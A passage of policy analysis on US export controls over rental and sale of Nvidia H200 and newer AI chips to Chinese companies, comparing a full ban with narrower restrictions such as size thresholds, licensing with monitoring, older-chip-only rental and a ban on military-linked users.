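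For those who want to slow China down, letting Chinese companies buy H200s is a bigger mistake than letting them rent. Asia Society argues that forcing these companies to rent abroad or use worse chips was a sign that the controls were working, and that selling them H200s undercuts this. RAND reaches a similar conclusion about sales, but because it wants China to rent instead. The current rules fit neither view well. A consistent policy would either ban sales as well as rentals or make H200s at least as easy to rent as to buy. The conflict matters less for now because Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China.

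### Narrower policies

The United States could restrict rental without banning it entirely. The table compares four such policies with a full ban, assuming each is enforced equally well.

| Policy | Computing power denied to Chinese companies | Who needs checking | What Washington could still watch | Cost in business and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | All legal purchases and rentals | Every customer, even for one chip | No lawful use | Highest |
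| Size threshold | Most large clusters | Customers who rent hundreds of chips | Small rentals | High, since large contracts bring in most of the money |
| Licensing with monitoring | Whatever BIS refuses | Large customers, in depth and repeatedly | Licensed work, if providers report it | Depends on how much BIS approves |
| Rental of older chips only | Blackwells and later chips | Anyone who rents a newer chip | Work on older chips | Moderate |
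| Ban on military-linked users | Little, unless the definition is broad | Every customer's links to the military | Most commercial work | Lowest, unless the definition is broad |

The threshold has a clear advantage over a full ban, which would require providers to establish the nationality of everyone who rents even a single chip for an afternoon. If a hundred Chinese start-ups each rented 757 H100s, the most that the current limit allows at one site, they would use 75,700 in total, only about 11 per cent of the capacity that Chinese companies may rent. A lower threshold might justify the extra checks, but a full ban probably wouldn't. The threshold's main weakness is that a large company can stay below it by splitting its work among providers, so the providers would need some way to compare their customers.

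Licensing with monitoring is meant to keep the benefits of rental. Washington could approve only data centres whose owners report each customer's use and agree to cut customers off on request. This would be easiest with American providers, as in Rhodium Group's first scenario. Even this policy would require the United States to stop smuggling and unlicensed rental first, because a Chinese company won't accept monitoring if it can rent the same chips without it. The drawback is that Chinese developers would keep much of their computing power, and inspectors still couldn't easily tell which commercial models might later help the military.

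Letting Chinese companies rent only older chips would bring the rental rules in line with the January sales policy, but it wouldn't limit the total computing power they could rent. To match the 36,000 B200s in its Malaysian plan, ByteDance would need about 83,000 H200s. At the servers' maximum power, these would draw roughly 106 megawatts before cooling, compared with 64 for the B200s. This would add considerable expense, but ByteDance could afford it. The restriction would slow Chinese companies more as chips improve, unless Washington kept moving the limit.

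A ban on military-linked users would do the least damage to ordinary trade, and export rules already forbid suppliers from knowingly supporting some military work. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) described a restriction on all Chinese cloud customers as infeasible and possibly harmful. It also said that renting abroad could become common if the gap between Chinese and foreign chips widened, which strengthens the case for a broader rule today. A narrow ban is hard to define because so many of the military's AI suppliers are civilian companies. A ban based on the Entity List would leave out Tencent, while one based on the Pentagon's list would cover Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and so come much closer to banning China's largest AI companies.
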